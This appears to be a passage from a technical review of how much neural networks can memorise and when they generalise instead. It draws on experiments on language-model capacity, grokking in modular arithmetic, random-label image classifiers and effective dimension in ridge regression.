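Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text without duplicates. They counted as memorisation only the bits that a model saved in compressing the text beyond what a stronger reference model could save, since the rest could come from general knowledge of language. Test loss rose as the dataset's size approached the model's capacity and dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it.

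They suggest that a model that can no longer store its examples separately has to share information between them, and so begins to generalise. This is the closest that experiments on language models come to the forced-adaptation argument. The peak occurred where the dataset matched the model's capacity. But a larger dataset also contains more information about language, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that extra information from the effect of limited storage.

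### What a token counts for

A token of real text makes a smaller demand on storage than a random one because the text before it partly predicts it. The fitted value of E from Hoffmann and colleagues is about 1.69, as *Agentic Large Language Models* reports, which is equivalent to 2.4 bits per token. A rough comparison with the measured capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter gives:

| Different tokens per parameter | Example | Unpredictable bits per parameter | Multiple of capacity |
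|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Text that would just fill the model | 3.5 | 1 |
| 20 | Chinchilla | 49 | 14 |
| 260 | Median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters, if it saw its text four times | 630 | 180 |

The estimate uses a value of E extrapolated from one text collection and a capacity measured on much smaller models, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 14 to put Chinchilla at its threshold. Compute-optimal models are therefore "near interpolation" only in the sense that n/p stays fixed as they grow. By this estimate, their training text far exceeds what they could memorise, and the excess is even larger for most current models.

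Another experiment by Morris and colleagues fits this estimate. They tried to tell from a model's loss on a passage whether it had been in the training set. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, they scored 0.96 with about 0.8 training tokens per parameter and 0.55 with about 7, where guessing scores 0.5. These scores describe an average passage in text without duplicates, so a much more heavily trained model could still store rare or repeated passages.

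Tokens are also not independent samples, because neighbouring tokens have almost the same preceding text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that datasets with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in duplication and coverage. Repeated text adds less than new text. From their fits, Huang and colleagues estimated that, for a model with 134 million parameters, four passes over the same text were equivalent to one pass over 3.0 to 3.9 times as much new text.

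Those repeats did not cause overfitting. Validation loss fell throughout four passes, even with only 12.5 different tokens per parameter, excluding embedding parameters. For the model with 271 million parameters, it fell from 2.47 to 2.34. By the same rough count, this text held about 23 bits per parameter, well above the model's capacity.

### Why measured capacities differ

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts, such as countries paired with arbitrary capitals. They looked for the smallest network that could recall every fact. On the larger datasets, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

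The number of bits stored per parameter depends heavily on which parameters are counted. In the largest test, the network memorised 49,920 facts of 14 bits each with about 321,000 parameters. But 99% of those parameters were in the embedding table, which holds one vector for each person, place or relation. If the table is left out of the count, the remaining 4,617 parameters would seem to store about 700,000 bits, or about 150 bits each.

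Capacity also depends on training. Basareh and colleagues showed each network every fact up to 40,000 times and searched widely for good training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the number of weights outside the table had to grow faster than the number of facts. With full tuning, it had to grow only as the square of the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that earlier studies underestimated how well capacity scales because those studies used too little tuning and training.

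A network with enough capacity to memorise its training examples may still learn the rule first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on half of all possible examples of division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a chosen prime. When trained on random labels, the same architecture stored about 0.785 bits per parameter.

With the prime 113, memorising the 6,328 training examples would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that mastered both the training and the test examples had slightly fewer. Somewhat larger networks could have memorised the training examples but still generalised without delay. Only networks above a still larger size consistently showed grokking, fitting the training set first and generalising later.

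Song and Ye explain this by whether a network memorises the data or learns the rule first. They timed memorisation on random labels with the same information content and found that it took about 12e^(11.1f) passes over the data, where f is the share of capacity that the data would fill. This is about 37 passes at f = 0.1 and 3,100 at f = 0.5. As a network gets larger, memorisation speeds up more than learning the rule does and eventually becomes faster. The size at which the two times are equal correlates with the start of grokking but does not match it exactly.

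These results support a weaker version of the claim about comparable numbers of samples and input dimensions. Networks are slow to memorise data that would fill much of their capacity, which gives them time to learn an easy rule first. The rule's advantage over memorisation appears before the network runs out of capacity, and it depends on how quickly the network can learn the rule.

### Image classifiers with random labels

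The October 2026 study *Memorization in image classification* examines what networks do after memorising. It trained 20 convolutional networks in each of three conditions, using the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection. The first condition kept the true labels, the second gave the real images random labels, and the third replaced the images with random pixels. Within each condition, the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

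Networks trained on true labels largely agreed on both training and new images. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident and disagreed more, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Agreement on new images therefore distinguished learning from memorisation here, much as it did for image generators trained on different faces.

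A second experiment varied the width of the networks and the number of images. In a convolutional network, p grows roughly as the square of the width, so to store a fixed number of labels per weight, the width would have to grow as n^0.5. With a fixed number of images per training step, the width needed to memorise the labels grew roughly as n^0.4 for random labels and n^0.5 to n^0.7 for random pixels. The number of parameters needed was therefore roughly proportional to n, as in the tangent model, though with different constants.

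Networks needed fewer passes through the training set to reach 95% training accuracy as the set grew. For n images, the number of passes was about a + b/n, where b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The constant a was 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels. With random labels, the formula gives about 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. Image generators, by contrast, need more passes through a larger set before they start copying it.

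With 108 images per step, the b/n term amounts to about 700 extra steps at any n. A larger training set spreads these steps over more images, so the term can shrink as n grows even if learning one image doesn't make others easier to learn through shared structure. The study did not identify what causes the extra steps, and it ran each combination of width and dataset size only once.

### Effective dimension

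Fixing the number of training samples per parameter (n/p) does not determine the number per input dimension (n/d), which also depends on what counts as the input. The largest model of Huang and colleagues has 680 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, and represents each token as a vector of 1,536 numbers. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would be trained on 13.6 billion tokens. If the input is a single token, d is 1,536, n/d is about 9 million and n/d² is about 5,800. If the input is a passage of 1,000 tokens, d is about 1.5 million, n/d is about 9,000 and n/d² is about 0.006.

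Neither choice of d reflects how many directions of the input matter. Most of the exact theory uses isotropic Gaussian inputs, but in real data a few directions usually account for much of the variance. For ridge regression, one can count the directions that the data and the penalty leave usable:

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda}{n-D}.$$

Here μ_i is the variance of the inputs in direction i, and D is called the effective dimension. A direction adds about 1 to D if its variance is far above κ, and almost 0 if its variance is far below κ. If the true weights are random with equal variance and the penalty λ is optimal, the excess test error for large n and d is σ²D/(n − D).

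In the earlier regression example, with d = 1,000, signal strength 1 and noise variance 0.25, training on n = 500 samples with isotropic inputs gives an effective dimension D of 360 and an error of 0.64. If the input variances instead fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, with the total signal strength unchanged, D drops to 50 and the error to 0.03. The training set then has ten samples per effective dimension, although n/d is still only 0.5.

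The model can still fit any 500 labels exactly, because all 1,000 directions have some variance. The minimum-norm exact fit has an error of about 0.48. A fast-decaying spectrum therefore makes the signal easier to learn without reducing the model's capacity to memorise, but the full benefit requires a penalty.

### Gaussian inputs and real data

Unequal variances alone do not invalidate the exact formulas. In Barbier and colleagues' test on digit images, Gaussian inputs with the same covariance as the images gave mostly accurate predictions. But as with random features, matching the covariance can fail when the labels depend on clusters in the inputs or when the network has learned a particular direction of the target.

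Structure in the target can also reduce the number of samples needed. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026) study wide quadratic networks with isotropic Gaussian inputs, noisy labels and a target whose eigenvalues fall as i^(−γ). With the best ridge penalty, the excess error falls as (n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ)), so for γ = 1 it halves whenever n quadruples. The error starts falling this way long before n reaches d². With too little regularisation, test error peaks when n is of order d².

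The equations behind these results have been proved only for the case where n/d² and the penalty stay fixed. Defilippis and colleagues used them at many other sample sizes and penalties, and the predictions matched simulations closely, including the constant factors. This is encouraging for practical networks, where neither quantity stays fixed.

The shape of the data also affects how easily a network can separate training examples in arbitrary ways, which Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) call shatterability in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*. They study two-layer ReLU networks at points where the training loss has low enough curvature for gradient descent with a given step size to be stable.

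Each ReLU unit is active on one side of a hyperplane. If the inputs lie on a sphere, a hyperplane can cut off a small cap that contains a single training point, so a unit can fit that point's label without changing the network's output at any other training point. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most n units can fit any labels in this way and still have low curvature, though they do not prove that gradient descent finds it. A point deep inside a cloud of data is harder to isolate, because every hyperplane through it has many points on both sides.

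They also prove that if the inputs lie in a few balls of dimension k, the generalisation gap of these low-curvature networks shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2k+4)), up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on d, but it is slow. For k = 2, halving the bound takes 256 times as many samples.

In 1,000 dimensions, isotropic Gaussian inputs lie close to a sphere, with almost all lengths between 29 and 34. By this argument, the standard inputs of the exact theory are unusually easy to memorise. Experiments give this mixed support. According to Liang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found random Gaussian inputs easier to overfit than real images. In *Memorization in image classification*, wide networks needed slightly fewer passes through the training data to memorise random pixels than real images with random labels, at least on large training sets with a fixed number of images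 per step. But random pixels required wider networks, so inputs that are quicker to memorise can still need more weights.
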